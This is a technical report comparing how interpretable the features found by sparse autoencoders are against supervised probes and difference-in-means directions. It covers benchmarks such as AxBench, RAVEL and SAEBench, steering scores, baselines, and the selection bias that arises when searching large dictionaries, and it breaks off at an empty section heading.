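# Baselines for Comparing the Interpretability of Feature Discovery Methods

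## What is compared, and what "more interpretable" can mean

Feature discovery is the search for parts of a trained neural network's internal state that correspond to something a person can understand. Supervised methods use examples that have some property and examples that lack it, and look for a pattern in the internal state that distinguishes the two groups. In unsupervised dictionary learning, an algorithm splits the internal state into many recurring parts without using labels, and people or language models then try to name the parts. Papers that compare the two approaches usually report a score for each. These scores mean little without baselines, which are the scores that a worthless method, a simple method or a perfect method would get.

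In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) made an early claim that one method's features were more interpretable than another's. They trained sparse autoencoders, the usual tool of dictionary learning, on small Pythia language models and took 150 features from each method they compared. GPT-4 wrote a short description of each feature, and a language model used the description to predict where the feature would be active in other text. Each feature's score was the correlation between its predicted and actual activity. The autoencoder's features scored higher on average than single neurons, random directions, and the output of two classical statistical techniques, principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). The lead shrank in deeper layers, with ICA scoring about as well by layer 4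 and the improvement minimal in the last layer.

Even if the verdict is right for what was tested, it depends on choices that the phrase "more interpretable" hides. One is which features to sample. The first five in one layer's dictionary scored from −0.11 to 0.57, so a dictionary with a good average can still contain many bad features. Another is whether to use labels. None of the competing methods used any, so the comparison didn't test whether a direction fitted to labelled examples of legal language would have beaten the feature that GPT-4 described as legal terms and court cases, which scored only 0.19. The comparison also didn't use a classifier, which is needed to measure how well each feature sorts labelled text. Finally, the score was a correlation based on a language model's guesses, so it measured neither a person's judgment nor an effect on the network's behavior. Two years later,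 Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) used labels and classifiers in *AXBENCH* and found nearly the opposite, with sparse autoencoders performing much worse than simple supervised directions. The two results don't contradict each other, because the papers measured different things.

### Activations, concepts and features

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. The rest of this report is about what people can read from these activations or write into them.

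A concept is a property of the input that a person can name, such as "is in French". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more broadly, for any reusable unit of information, whether or not people have a name for it. People can't label examples of a concept they have no name for, so a comparison that relies on labels covers only concepts they can name. Dictionary learning might also find some unnamed concepts, but it would get no credit for them.

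A feature is a direction in activation space, or more generally a function of the activation, that someone proposes as the network's representation of a concept. Barez and colleagues define it more strictly, requiring that the feature's activity both predict the concept and have a causal bearing on it. Under their definition, a direction that picks out French text perfectly but has no influence on the output would not be a feature. This is a sensible standard for a finished result, but candidates can't be required to meet it before they are compared, because the purpose of the comparison is to find out which ones do.

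### Directions from labels

Take a set of activations $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, equal to 1 where the concept is present and 0 where it is absent. A linear probe is a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activation's entries and squeezes it into a probability with the sigmoid function $\sigma$:

$$p(x)=\sigma(w\cdot x+b)$$

Training picks the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that minimize the cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the probe puts more confidence in wrong answers:

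$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[y_i\log p(x_i)+(1-y_i)\log(1-p(x_i))\big]$$

The weight vector $w$ is the proposed feature. Difference-in-means gets a direction from the same labels with no training, by subtracting the average activation of the negative examples $X^-$ from that of the positive examples $X^+$:

$$w_{\text{DM}}=\frac{1}{|X^+|}\sum_{x\in X^+}x\;-\;\frac{1}{|X^-|}\sum_{x\in X^-}x$$

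The dot product $w_{\text{DM}}\cdot x$ then measures how strongly the concept is present. The two directions can differ because a probe can put weight on any quirk of the data that helps separate the classes, while difference-in-means uses only the class averages.

Concept activation vectors, which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced for image classifiers, are close relatives of the probe. An analyst gathers, say, thirty pictures of striped things and a batch of random pictures, trains a linear classifier to tell their activations apart, and takes the vector $v$ at right angles to the classifier's boundary. What was new was the use they made of it. Let $h_k(x)$ be the score that the rest of the network gives to class $k$ when the activation is $x$. The sensitivity of that class to the concept is the directional derivative

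$$S_k(x)=\nabla h_k(x)\cdot v$$

which is positive if a small push toward "striped" raises the score for, say, "zebra". The share of zebra pictures with a positive sensitivity summarizes the whole class. A probe's accuracy shows that the information is there; this quantity concerns what the rest of the network does with it.

### Directions without labels

The obvious place to look for features is the single neuron, and it often disappoints, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition: the network represents more features than it has dimensions, and so has to store them as overlapping directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write the hypothesis as a sparse sum,

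$$x=\sum_{j=1}^{m}a_j f_j ,\qquad m\gg d,$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in the activation, the $f_j$ are feature directions, and almost all of the coefficients $a_j$ are zero for any given token. If that is how networks store information, an algorithm that looks for sparse sums should find the $f_j$ without anyone telling it what they mean.

Barez and colleagues point out that neurons can respond to many things even when features do not outnumber neurons, and that dictionary learning can find readable features even where there is no superposition. A readable dictionary is therefore weak evidence for superposition, the hypothesis that motivated dictionary learning.

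A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that people train to find such sums. In the standard form that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give, an encoder turns the activation into a much longer code $z$, a decoder rebuilds the activation from the code, and training minimizes the error of the rebuilding plus a penalty on the size of the code:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

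$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The penalty $\lVert z\rVert_1$ is the sum of the code's entries and pushes most of them to zero. A larger $\lambda$ gives a sparser code and a worse reconstruction. Researchers usually fix the length of the decoder's columns, since otherwise the SAE could shrink its code and lengthen the columns to match, which would lower the penalty without making the code sparser. Newer designs replace the penalty with a rule, such as keeping only a fixed number of the largest entries.

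Each entry $z_j$ of the code is a latent with two vectors. Its encoder vector, a row of the encoder, determines when the latent is active, and its decoder vector, a column of the decoder, is what the latent contributes to the reconstruction. Wu and colleagues use the encoder vector to test an SAE on recognizing a concept and the decoder vector to test it on changing the model's output. A linear probe has one vector for both tests. So "the SAE's feature" can mean two objects within a single paper, and a good result for one does not imply a good result for the other.

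The loss has no term for concepts or human understanding. Sparse codes are often readable, but that is an empirical finding. Karvonen and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an infinitely wide SAE that uses exactly one latent per input could in theory reconstruct everything perfectly without giving any insight.

### Four claims under one word

An SAE might have a latent described as "text in French". Someone who calls this latent interpretable might mean that a person who reads the description can predict which inputs will activate it. They might mean that the latent's value separates French from other text. They might mean that adding its direction to the activation, which researchers call steering, makes the model answer in French without otherwise changing its behavior. Or they might mean that the network relies on this direction to determine which language to produce.

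Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, surveyed 138 studies of SAEs, with a literature cutoff in October 2026, and described what counts as weaker and stronger evidence for four claims that match these fairly closely. Their grades apply to a claim in a given setting, so a paper can do well on one claim and badly on another.

| Claim | Weak evidence | Moderate evidence | Stronger evidence |
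|---|---|---|---|
| A person can understand the feature | A label that rests on selected active examples | The description predicts activity on new examples, active and inactive | It also holds up against near-misses and counterexamples, and tells the feature apart from similar ones |
| The feature predicts a concept | A correlation in the training data | Performance on held-out data, next to a relevant baseline | Tests of generalization and calibration, equal supervision, checks for confounds and leaks |
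| Editing the feature changes behavior as described | A few chosen successes | Improvement over a baseline, with other abilities measured | Rivals with equally careful feature selection and control, plus robustness, side effects and persistence |
| The network itself uses the feature | Joint activity, or a behavioral change without proper controls | A targeted edit with the predicted effect | Inputs that differ only in meaning, controls for reconstruction error, tests of other pathways |

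The same successful edit can appear in two rows. It is direct evidence that editing the feature can control the network's behavior, but only moderate evidence that the network uses the feature without intervention.

In practice, a more interpretable SAE is not always better for steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three language models and scored each SAE on how well its latents match their descriptions and on how well they steer. They compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that both scores put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. Tau was 0.298. Ignoring ties, this means the more interpretable SAE in a pair was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. When they kept only latents that strongly shift the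 model's next-word probabilities, the association fell to about zero. These scores are averages over each SAE's latents, so the result applies to choosing between SAEs. It does not show that interpretable latents are worse for steering than uninterpretable ones in the same SAE.

Tests of prediction and editing can rank two methods in opposite orders. In Wu and colleagues' benchmark, linear probes averaged 0.940 on recognizing concepts (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance), while SAEs averaged 0.695. On steering, scored from 0 to 2, the probes got 0.098 and the SAEs 0.165. Difference-in-means, which is also supervised, beat the SAEs on both tasks, so the reversal does not apply to supervised methods in general.

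The gap between "editing works" and "the network uses it" is harder to see in experiments, but Lamsiyah and colleagues have a toy case that makes it plain. They built it on an earlier argument by Makelov and colleagues. Let the activation have three entries, and let the output be the sum of the last two, $g(x)=x_2+x_3$. Input A gives the activation $(2,0,1)$ and so the output 1. Input B gives $(0,0,0)$ and the output 0. The first entry differs between A and B, but nothing downstream reads it. The second could change the output but stays at zero on both inputs. The third entry does all the work. Now propose the direction $v=(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ as the feature, and copy A's value along $v$ into B:

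$$x_B' = x_B+v\,\big(v\cdot(x_A-x_B)\big)=(1,1,0),\qquad g(x_B')=1$$

The edited B now produces A's output. The direction $v$ also separates A from B, so it would pass as a predictor too. But the third entry, which carries the difference in the unedited network, did not change. The edit took its signal from an entry that the network ignores and sent it through one that is normally inactive. Lamsiyah and colleagues do not claim that every trained SAE fails like this. The opposite error can also occur. If a network has a backup route, deleting a feature that it uses may change nothing.

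### How the common scores work

The autointerp score tests the first claim, that a person can understand the feature, by using a language model in place of the person. In one prompt, the model reads passages where the feature is active and describes the feature. In another, it reads the description and a shuffled set of new passages and predicts which ones activate the feature. Cunningham and colleagues score the correlation between predicted and actual activity, while Karvonen and colleagues score the fraction of passages that the model classifies correctly. People quote both as "the interpretability score", but a value of 0.57 is respectable in the first paper and would be close to guessing in the second if half of the test passages activate the feature.

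Sparse probing measures how well a few latents predict a concept. The post that launched *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) describes 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets, among them the language of a document, the profession in a short biography and the sentiment of a review. Each task has 4,000 training and 1,000 test examples. The procedure runs each text through the SAE, averages every latent over the tokens, and keeps the $k$ latents whose averages differ most between positive and negative examples. It then fits a logistic regression, which is a linear probe, to those $k$ averages alone, and the probe's accuracy on the test set is the score. With $k=1$, a high score means that a single latent nearly coincides with the concept. The score also depends on how the latents are selected, how they are pooled over tokens, and which classifier is used. These steps make up the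 readout, so comparing two methods with different readouts does not compare their features alone.

Detection AUC also addresses prediction but needs no cutoff between "yes" and "no". It is the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one,

$$\text{AUC}=P\big(s(x^+)>s(x^-)\big),$$

so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Wu and colleagues used it on 500 concepts, with 144 training examples and about 72 test examples for each, all of them synthetic text from language models. The test set includes hard negatives, passages that use a related word in a different sense. Since the labels belong to passages and the methods score tokens, something has to turn many token scores into one. The paper describes this step as taking the maximum where it defines the task and as taking the mean where it reports the results. The difference is not trivial for a sparse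 latent, which may be active on one token in a hundred: the maximum keeps that token, and the mean all but erases it.

Causal editing on RAVEL addresses the claim about behavior. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, assembled entities of five types, each with several attributes; their 3,552 cities, for instance, have a country, a continent, a language, a timezone and a latitude and longitude. To test a feature for "continent", an experimenter runs the model on a sentence about Tokyo, reads off the feature's value, and writes that value into a run on a sentence about Paris. The prompt "Paris is in the continent of" should now produce "Asia". The prompt "People in Paris speak" should still produce "French". The Cause score is the share of prompts where the target attribute changes to the new entity's value. The Iso score, for isolation, is the share where another attribute keeps its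 old value, averaged over all the other attributes. The overall score is their plain average:

$$\text{Disentangle}=\tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{Cause}+\text{Iso})$$

Because the experimenters keep mainly prompts that the model already answers correctly, an edit that does nothing gets an Iso score near 1 and a Cause score near 0, for an overall score of about 0.5. An edit that replaces everything about Paris with Tokyo also scores around 0.5, with a high Cause score and a low Iso score, so an overall score of 0.5 does not mean that the edit half succeeded.

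To compute any of the four scores, someone must first decide which feature goes with which concept. For a probe, the labels determine this. For an SAE, one can start from a concept and find the latent that best detects it, or start from a latent and find the concept that best describes it. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats both human concepts and latents as sets of data points, and shows that these two approaches can give different matches. For example, the latent that best detects French may be better described by another concept.

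### Floor, rival and ceiling

The do-nothing edit on RAVEL is an example of a floor, the score that chance or an untrained system gets. Floors are often higher than people expect, and a metric's scale rarely shows where they are. Kim and colleagues noticed early that a classifier trained on a randomly chosen set of pictures still yields a concept activation vector, and that nothing about the vector's form shows it is meaningless. They therefore retrained the vector many times, typically 500, against different batches of random pictures, and rejected a concept unless its scores differed consistently from 0.5. For SAEs, the matching floors come from dictionaries with random parts and from untrained networks. Korznikov and colleagues found that dictionaries with random parts can come close to fully trained ones on standard scores, and *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained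 and Random Transformers* (2025) found a similar result for untrained networks. In vision models, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, found only two measures that reliably distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones, and they had proposed both measures themselves.

A rival is the simplest other method that gets the same information. The PCA and ICA that Cunningham and colleagues used were fair rivals for testing which unlabelled decomposition is easiest to interpret, but not for finding a concept the researcher can already name, where a probe could use the available labels. For that case, Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a well-tuned supervised probe given the same number of labels. For controlling the output, they recommend also comparing against directions taken directly from the activations.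 "The same information" includes the number of candidates each method produces, as well as labels. Karvonen and colleagues offer PCA as a baseline for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, where it yields 2,304 components, one for each entry of the activation. Some of the SAEs it is compared with have 65,000 latents or more. If the test picks the best single candidate for each concept, the SAE has far more chances to match by luck.

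A ceiling is a known right answer. Real networks seldom have one, so Korznikov and colleagues created synthetic 100-dimensional activations, each a sum of about 20 directions drawn from a known set of 3,200. In the more realistic version, where some features are common and most are rare, all four SAE designs they tested explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions and the best recovered 43%. Without the known directions to check against, the 71% would have looked like a success. How far this result applies to real networks depends on whether real activations are sparse sums of this kind, but SAEs rely on the same assumption, and they did poorly here even though it held exactly.

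Where the right answer is unknown, a supervised probe often stands in for it. One of the SAEBench tests starts from a classifier that has picked up an unwanted cue, such as gender in a task about professions, and measures how much of the damage the removal of a few latents repairs:

$$\frac{A_{\text{abl}}-A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}}-A_{\text{base}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{base}}$ is the accuracy before the repair, $A_{\text{abl}}$ the accuracy after it, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ the accuracy of a probe trained directly on the wanted concept. The formula sets a floor at 0 and a ceiling at 1, which makes scores from different tasks easier to compare. With the probe as the ceiling, an SAE can normally do no better than tie with it, whereas it could beat the same probe if the two were compared as rival methods. On RAVEL, the highest achievable score is uncertain. Huang and colleagues warn that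 a model may store two attributes so entangled that no feature could score 1 on both halves, in which case a method scoring 0.8 might already have separated them as far as possible.

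## Giving both methods the same labels and the same choice of features

A supervised direction for "is in French" is labeled from the start, because someone fitted it to examples of French. With an SAE, a researcher has to find the matching latent among thousands and then name it, and either step can go wrong even if the dictionary contains an excellent latent for French. A low score for the SAE may therefore come from a bad dictionary, a bad search or a bad description. The SAE's score can also be too high if the researcher uses the test labels to search the dictionary, because the SAE then gets thousands of tries while the supervised method gets one.

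### Where labels enter an SAE pipeline

SAEs are trained without supervision, but researchers often use labels afterwards. For example, *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for recovering concepts, uses publicly released SAEs and scores every latent by how well it separates positive from negative examples before selecting any. Labels can be used in this way at four steps.

| Step | What labels do for the SAE | What matching requires |
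|---|---|---|
| Choosing the latent | They rank all latents by how well each separates positives from negatives | The supervised method trains on the same examples, and neither method touches the test set |
| Naming it | They give the latent the name of the label it matches best | Both features take their names from the labels, or both get a description from the same describer |
| Setting a threshold for "yes" | They pick the cutoff that gives the best classification | Both cutoffs come from the same validation examples, or the score needs no cutoff, as with AUC |
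| Setting the steering strength | Ratings of trial outputs show which strength works best | Both methods get the same number of strengths, trial prompts and ratings |

The supervision in the last row is easy to overlook because nobody annotates text. A judge who rates trial outputs for "does this mention France?" is supplying labels, so a method that gets more of those ratings has had more supervision.

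An SAE and the methods it is compared with can be matched by giving none of them labels. But if the researcher has labels for a known concept, the SAE should have access to them.

### AxBench

Wu and colleagues' benchmark, AxBench, is useful here because it includes an SAE both with and without the labels. Its concepts are descriptions of SAE latents, published on the website Neuronpedia and mostly written by GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4o-mini. The latents belong to Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. The benchmark uses 500 descriptions for each of four tasks, which cover two layers of Gemma-2-2B and two of Gemma-2-9B. Every concept therefore has a latent that supposedly represents it, which seems to give the SAE an advantage.

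For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 positive training texts by answering instructions and working the concept into each answer. The 72 ordinary negatives are the Gemma model under study's answers to other instructions, so the positives and negatives differ in author as well as in concept. GPT-4o-mini also wrote hard negatives, which appear only in the test data (a text about a river bank might test a feature for finance). SAEs can be trained without labels, but a full set of 144 labeled training examples cost only about $0.008, so labels are cheap, at least for concepts that a language model can write about.

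For steering, the researchers sampled ten everyday instructions per concept and tried 14 strengths for each method. GPT-4o-mini gave every response three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for whether it contained the concept, addressed the instruction, and was fluent. The score for a response is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero. The researchers used five of the instructions to choose the strength separately for each method and concept, and the other five to compute the reported score.

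The results below are averages over the four tasks.

| Method | What it gets for each concept | Detection AUC | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The concept's description | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (finetuning of internal representations) | Positive texts | – | 0.741 |
| Full finetuning (Gemma-2-2B only) | Positive texts | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA (finetuning with few added weights) | Positive texts | – | 0.615 |
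| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained to detect and steer) | All labelled texts | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | All labelled texts | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, latent with the matching description | The published description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE-A, latent with the best training AUC | All labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear artificial tomography (main axis of differences between random pairs) | The texts, without their labels | 0.712 | 0.127 |
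| PCA | Positive texts | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | All labelled texts | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Supervised steering vector | Positive texts | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| Word counts | All labelled texts | 0.914 | – |
| Integrated gradients | All labelled texts | 0.426 | – |
| Input times gradient | All labelled texts | 0.246 | – |

The two SAE rows use the same dictionaries but choose the latent differently. The plain SAE row uses the latent whose published description supplied the concept, while SAE-A uses the latent with the highest AUC on the 144 training texts. This change raised the SAE's detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 and cut its deficit against difference-in-means from 0.247 to 0.025, so about nine tenths of the gap came from the choice of latent. The dictionaries usually contained a latent that detected the concept well, but it was usually not the one whose description supplied the concept.

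SAEs therefore lose badly at detection mostly because of their descriptions. Wu and colleagues note that the descriptions lean toward single words and miss higher-level ideas, which partly explains the poor results. Those results still matter to someone who plans to browse a dictionary by its descriptions, but they are much weaker evidence about what the latents contain. SAE-A still lost with the same labels, and the small remaining deficit is the better estimate of how much the dictionary itself lowers performance in this test.

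The SAEs were also handicapped on Gemma-2-2B because they were made for the base model, while the benchmark uses the instruction-tuned model, for which Gemma Scope had no SAEs. But class balance does not explain the plain SAE's low score. When the researchers added 3,600 negatives, so that only about 1% of the texts were positive, the ranking of the methods barely changed.

On steering, the labels didn't help the SAE at all. SAE-A scored 0.157 and the plain SAE 0.165.

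### Why the best detector may steer badly

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, show why good detection need not imply good steering. Let $H$ be the activation, $F(H)$ some output of the model, such as the log-probability of an answer, and $\Delta(H)$ the edit. For small edits, the average effect on the output is

$$\alpha(\Delta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H)^{\top}\nabla F(H)\big].$$

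Running a network on ordinary text reveals $F$ only at the activations that the text produces. Two networks could give the same outputs at all of those activations and still respond differently to an edit that moves the activation outside that set. So in general, a statistic computed only from natural activations and outputs, such as a correlation, a class-mean difference or a probe's weight, cannot determine $\alpha$. The gradient $\nabla F$ supplies the missing information and takes one backward pass per prompt.

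In one example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Setting the top-ranked latent for the task to zero barely changed this probability, while setting the 23rd-ranked latent to zero raised it to 0.403, even though the first edit was four times as large. They picked this example after the fact, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how common it is. Across four pairs of model and SAE, gradients correctly predicted the sign of the effect of deleting a latent in 91–97% of the cases with a nonzero effect, compared with 17–35% for a linear probe.

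The linear probe's results in AxBench show that supervised directions have the same problem. A comparison of steering should select candidates by their effect on the output for both methods or for neither.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, offer a way to choose latents by effect that needs no concept labels. They multiply a latent's decoder vector by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into scores for each vocabulary token, and keep the 20 tokens with the highest scores. These are the words the latent should promote. They then run the model on a neutral opening, "In my experience,", amplify the latent strongly, and see whether any of the 20 tokens becomes likely. With $p$ the probability of the best-ranked of these tokens, $r$ its rank and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary, the output score is the increase in

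$$\Big(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\,p .$$

A separate input score measures how many of the tokens that activate the latent most strongly are also among the 20 it promotes. High input scores were common in early layers and high output scores in late ones, and few latents scored high on both. A latent for "primary", for example, had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Amplifying it had no apparent effect at moderate strength and made the model repeat "school school school" at high strength.

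Dropping latents with low output scores raised the average number of promoted tokens per generated text from about 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4 at the strictest cutoff. Random subsets of the same size brought no significant improvement, so having fewer latents does not explain the increase. But the test is partly circular because the filter and the outcome both depend on the same 20 tokens.

The AxBench concepts give a more independent test, since a judge rates the text against a description. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement there, but most of it at the later layer did not come from the filter:

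| Gemma-2-9B | SAE, Wu and colleagues | SAE, rerun without filter | SAE, rerun with filter | Difference-in-means, Wu and colleagues | ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 20 | 0.191 | 0.293 | 0.546 | 0.322 | 0.630 |
| Layer 31 | 0.140 | 0.387 | 0.470 | 0.158 | 0.401 |

At layer 20, the rerun alone multiplied the score by 1.5, and the filter multiplied it by a further 1.9. At layer 31, the rerun multiplied it by 2.8 and the filter by only 1.2. The rerun used different instructions and a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It also averaged each of the three ratings over the test responses before taking the harmonic mean, whereas Wu and colleagues took the harmonic mean for each response first. For example, if one response gets ratings of 2, 2 and 0 and another gets 0, 2 and 2, each has a harmonic mean of zero, so their average is zero. Averaging the ratings first gives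 1, 2 and 1, which have a harmonic mean of 1.2. The new order can never give a lower score than the old one. The supervised methods did not benefit from it, because their scores come from the original benchmark.

The averages also cover different concepts: the filtered one includes only those whose latents pass the filter, while the rivals' include all 500. A person who wants to steer toward a concept whose latent failed gets nothing from the SAE. A fair test would run difference-in-means on the surviving concepts with the same judge, or count each rejected concept as a failure. The output score could also screen supervised directions, since it only requires a vector to add. Selecting latents by their effects probably helps, as the comparison within the rerun suggests, but we can't conclude from these numbers that the SAE has caught up with ReFT-r1.

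### Jørgensen and Hansen's reply

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, went further and let labels both choose the latents and name them. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites whose users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For each post and latent, they computed the share of tokens on which the latent is active, and predicted that a tag applies if this share exceeds a threshold. They then scored every pair of tag and latent with a version of F1, a measure that balances missed positives against false alarms:

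$$F_1^{c}=\frac{2\,\mathrm{TPR}}{2\,\mathrm{TPR}+\frac{1-\pi_0}{\pi_0}\,\mathrm{FPR}+\mathrm{FNR}}$$

TPR is the share of tagged posts that the latent catches, FNR the share it misses, and FPR the share of other posts it wrongly flags. The researchers set $\pi_0$, the assumed frequency of the tag, to 0.001, so false alarms lower the score sharply. A latent that catches 80% of baseball posts and flags 1% of the others would score 0.88 with $\pi_0=0.5$, but only 0.14 with $\pi_0=0.001$. The researchers dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts, removed latents with low output scores, and kept the best 50 pairs for each site.

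With the tags as names, latents from several sites steered Gemma-2-9B less well than prompting but about as well as the LoRA reference, for which Wu and colleagues had reported 0.602 and 0.580 on that model. This is far better than the SAE results in AxBench would suggest, but feature selection was not the only change.

The concepts changed most visibly. The tags include "dinosaur", "alcohol" and "formula-1", while AxBench has concepts such as "Statements about the nature and condition of entities", and it is hard to say what a response steered toward that should look like. Prompting also scored higher on the tags than on Neuronpedia's descriptions, which suggests that the tags were easier for every method. Jørgensen and Hansen argue that easier labels can't fully explain the result, because the gap between SAE steering and prompting also mostly closed on the concept rating alone. That is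 reasonable, but a ceiling could have caused some of the narrowing, because the rating stops at 2 and prompting had less room to rise on easy concepts.

The researchers also used much sparser SAEs, with about 10 latents active per token. They tested whether this mattered and found that SAEs with more active latents steered about as well. They also intervened differently, fixing the latent at a chosen value, whereas AxBench adds a multiple of the decoder vector. This change is unlikely to explain the improvement, because fixing the value did worse on average in Wu and colleagues' ablation (0.088 against 0.165).

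Jørgensen and Hansen tuned the steering strength separately for each pair of latent and tag. According to its paper, AxBench also chose a strength separately for every method and concept, although Jørgensen and Hansen describe it as having used one strength for all features. Jørgensen and Hansen did tune more extensively. They tried 20 strengths on 20 instructions with repeated four-way cross-validation, so each choice was based on 15 instructions, compared with five in AxBench.

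A control run helps with several of these differences at once. The researchers steered with 100 random latents in the new setup, using their Neuronpedia descriptions, and the results were largely consistent with the original low scores. So the new tuning and intervention alone do not make ordinary latents steer well. In another comparison, both random latents and those chosen by the new procedure kept their Neuronpedia descriptions, and the chosen latents still steered better, even without the output score. This is the best evidence that using labels to choose latents matters apart from giving them better descriptions. However, latents that track popular forum topics may also tend to have simpler descriptions.

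Labels did not improve SAE-A's steering but seem to help here, and the difference in data may explain why. With the 72 negatives in AxBench's training set, a latent that wrongly flags 1% of texts will flag fewer than one on average, so it is hard to tell apart from a latent that flags none. On Stack Exchange, the same 1% lowers the score a lot. Nobody has tested this explanation by running the new selection rule on AxBench's concepts.

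Keeping the best 50 pairs selects concepts as well as latents, because it discards tags that no latent matches well, so the effects of the two choices can't be separated. LoRA did not get this advantage, because its reference score is an average over AxBench's concepts, and nobody trained it on the tags. The missing baseline is a supervised method, ideally difference-in-means as well as LoRA, trained on the same tagged posts and steered toward the same 50 tags with the same tuning. Without this comparison, the result shows that some SAE latents steer well for some concepts, but not whether the SAE was needed to find those directions. The procedure may also depend on the model, since the researchers could not get good steering from Llama-3.1-8B with another collection of SAEs.

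### What a search costs

Suppose a researcher searches a dictionary in which no latent is related to the concept. The best latent will still look useful on the data used to select it, and the researcher can calculate how useful it will look.

If a latent is useless, every ordering of its values over the labelled texts is equally likely. Its AUC then has a mean of 0.5. With $n_+$ positives and $n_-$ negatives, the standard deviation is

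$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{n_++n_-+1}{12\,n_+n_-}} .$$

For 72 of each, this is $\sqrt{145/62{,}208}\approx 0.048$. A single useless latent will therefore score between about 0.41 and 0.59 nineteen times out of twenty. But the largest of 16,384 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average about 3.98 standard deviations above the mean, so the best useless latent reaches about

$$0.5+3.98\times 0.048\approx 0.69 .$$

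On new data it falls back to 0.5.

A dictionary eight times as large, with 131,072 latents, raises the figure only to about 0.71. The number of labels matters far more. With 8 positives and 8 negatives, a useless latent ranks all the positives first with probability 1 in 12,870, so a dictionary of 16,384 latents should contain about one that separates the two classes perfectly by luck.

The calculation assumes that the latents are independent, that their values have no ties, and that the normal approximation holds far out in the tail. Real latents are often correlated, which leaves the search fewer distinct chances and lowers the maximum. They are also sparse, so many of their values are tied at zero. If each latent is active on a tenth of the texts, the standard deviation of its AUC is about 0.025, and the best of 16,384 reaches about 0.60 by chance. So 0.69 is a cautious figure for a real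 dictionary. One can avoid the assumptions by repeatedly shuffling the labels, rerunning the whole search, and recording the best AUC. Klotz and colleagues make a related correction for vision models by matching concepts to an untrained SAE with the same procedure and subtracting its score.

The remedy for the bias itself is simple. Write latent $j$'s score on the selection data as $A_j=\theta_j+\varepsilon_j$, where $\theta_j$ is its true AUC and $\varepsilon_j$ is luck with an average of zero. Choosing the highest $A_j$ favours latents with a high $\theta_j$ and also latents with a lucky $\varepsilon_j$, so the winner's luck is positive on average. On separate data the same latent gets a fresh error $\varepsilon'_j$, which had no part in the choice:

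$$\mathbb{E}\big[\theta_{j^*}+\varepsilon'_{j^*}\mid j^*\big]=\theta_{j^*}.$$

The second score is an unbiased estimate for the chosen latent $j^*$. Selecting the latent therefore requires a separate split from the one used for scoring, as does using the labels to set any threshold or strength. The supervised method also needs separate splits for fitting and scoring, since a linear probe with 2,304 weights can fit almost any labelling of 144 examples.

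AxBench chose SAE-A's latent using the training texts and measured its AUC of 0.917 on the test texts, so luck in the search can't explain the score. A strong latent often scores just as well on new data. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), one latent had an AUC of 0.832 on the data used to discover it and 0.840 on held-out data. The bias from choosing and scoring a latent on the same data is a serious problem mainly when labels are few or the real signal is weak, which is also when researchers are most tempted to search harder.

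Searches also favour rare concepts, because scores based on few examples vary most. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes splitting 1,200 text sequences into 60% for training the SAE, 20% for choosing a concept for each latent, and 20% for testing that choice. At first, the twelve "most selective" latents had top tokens that occurred only 3 to 29 times in held-out text, too few for an intervention test. The fix was to score only concepts with at least 60 occurrences. Jørgensen and Hansen's minimum of 50 posts per tag serves the same purpose. They also excluded one layer and four sites from tuning, which applies the rule about splits to the settings of the whole procedure.

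### Hiding the name and the origin

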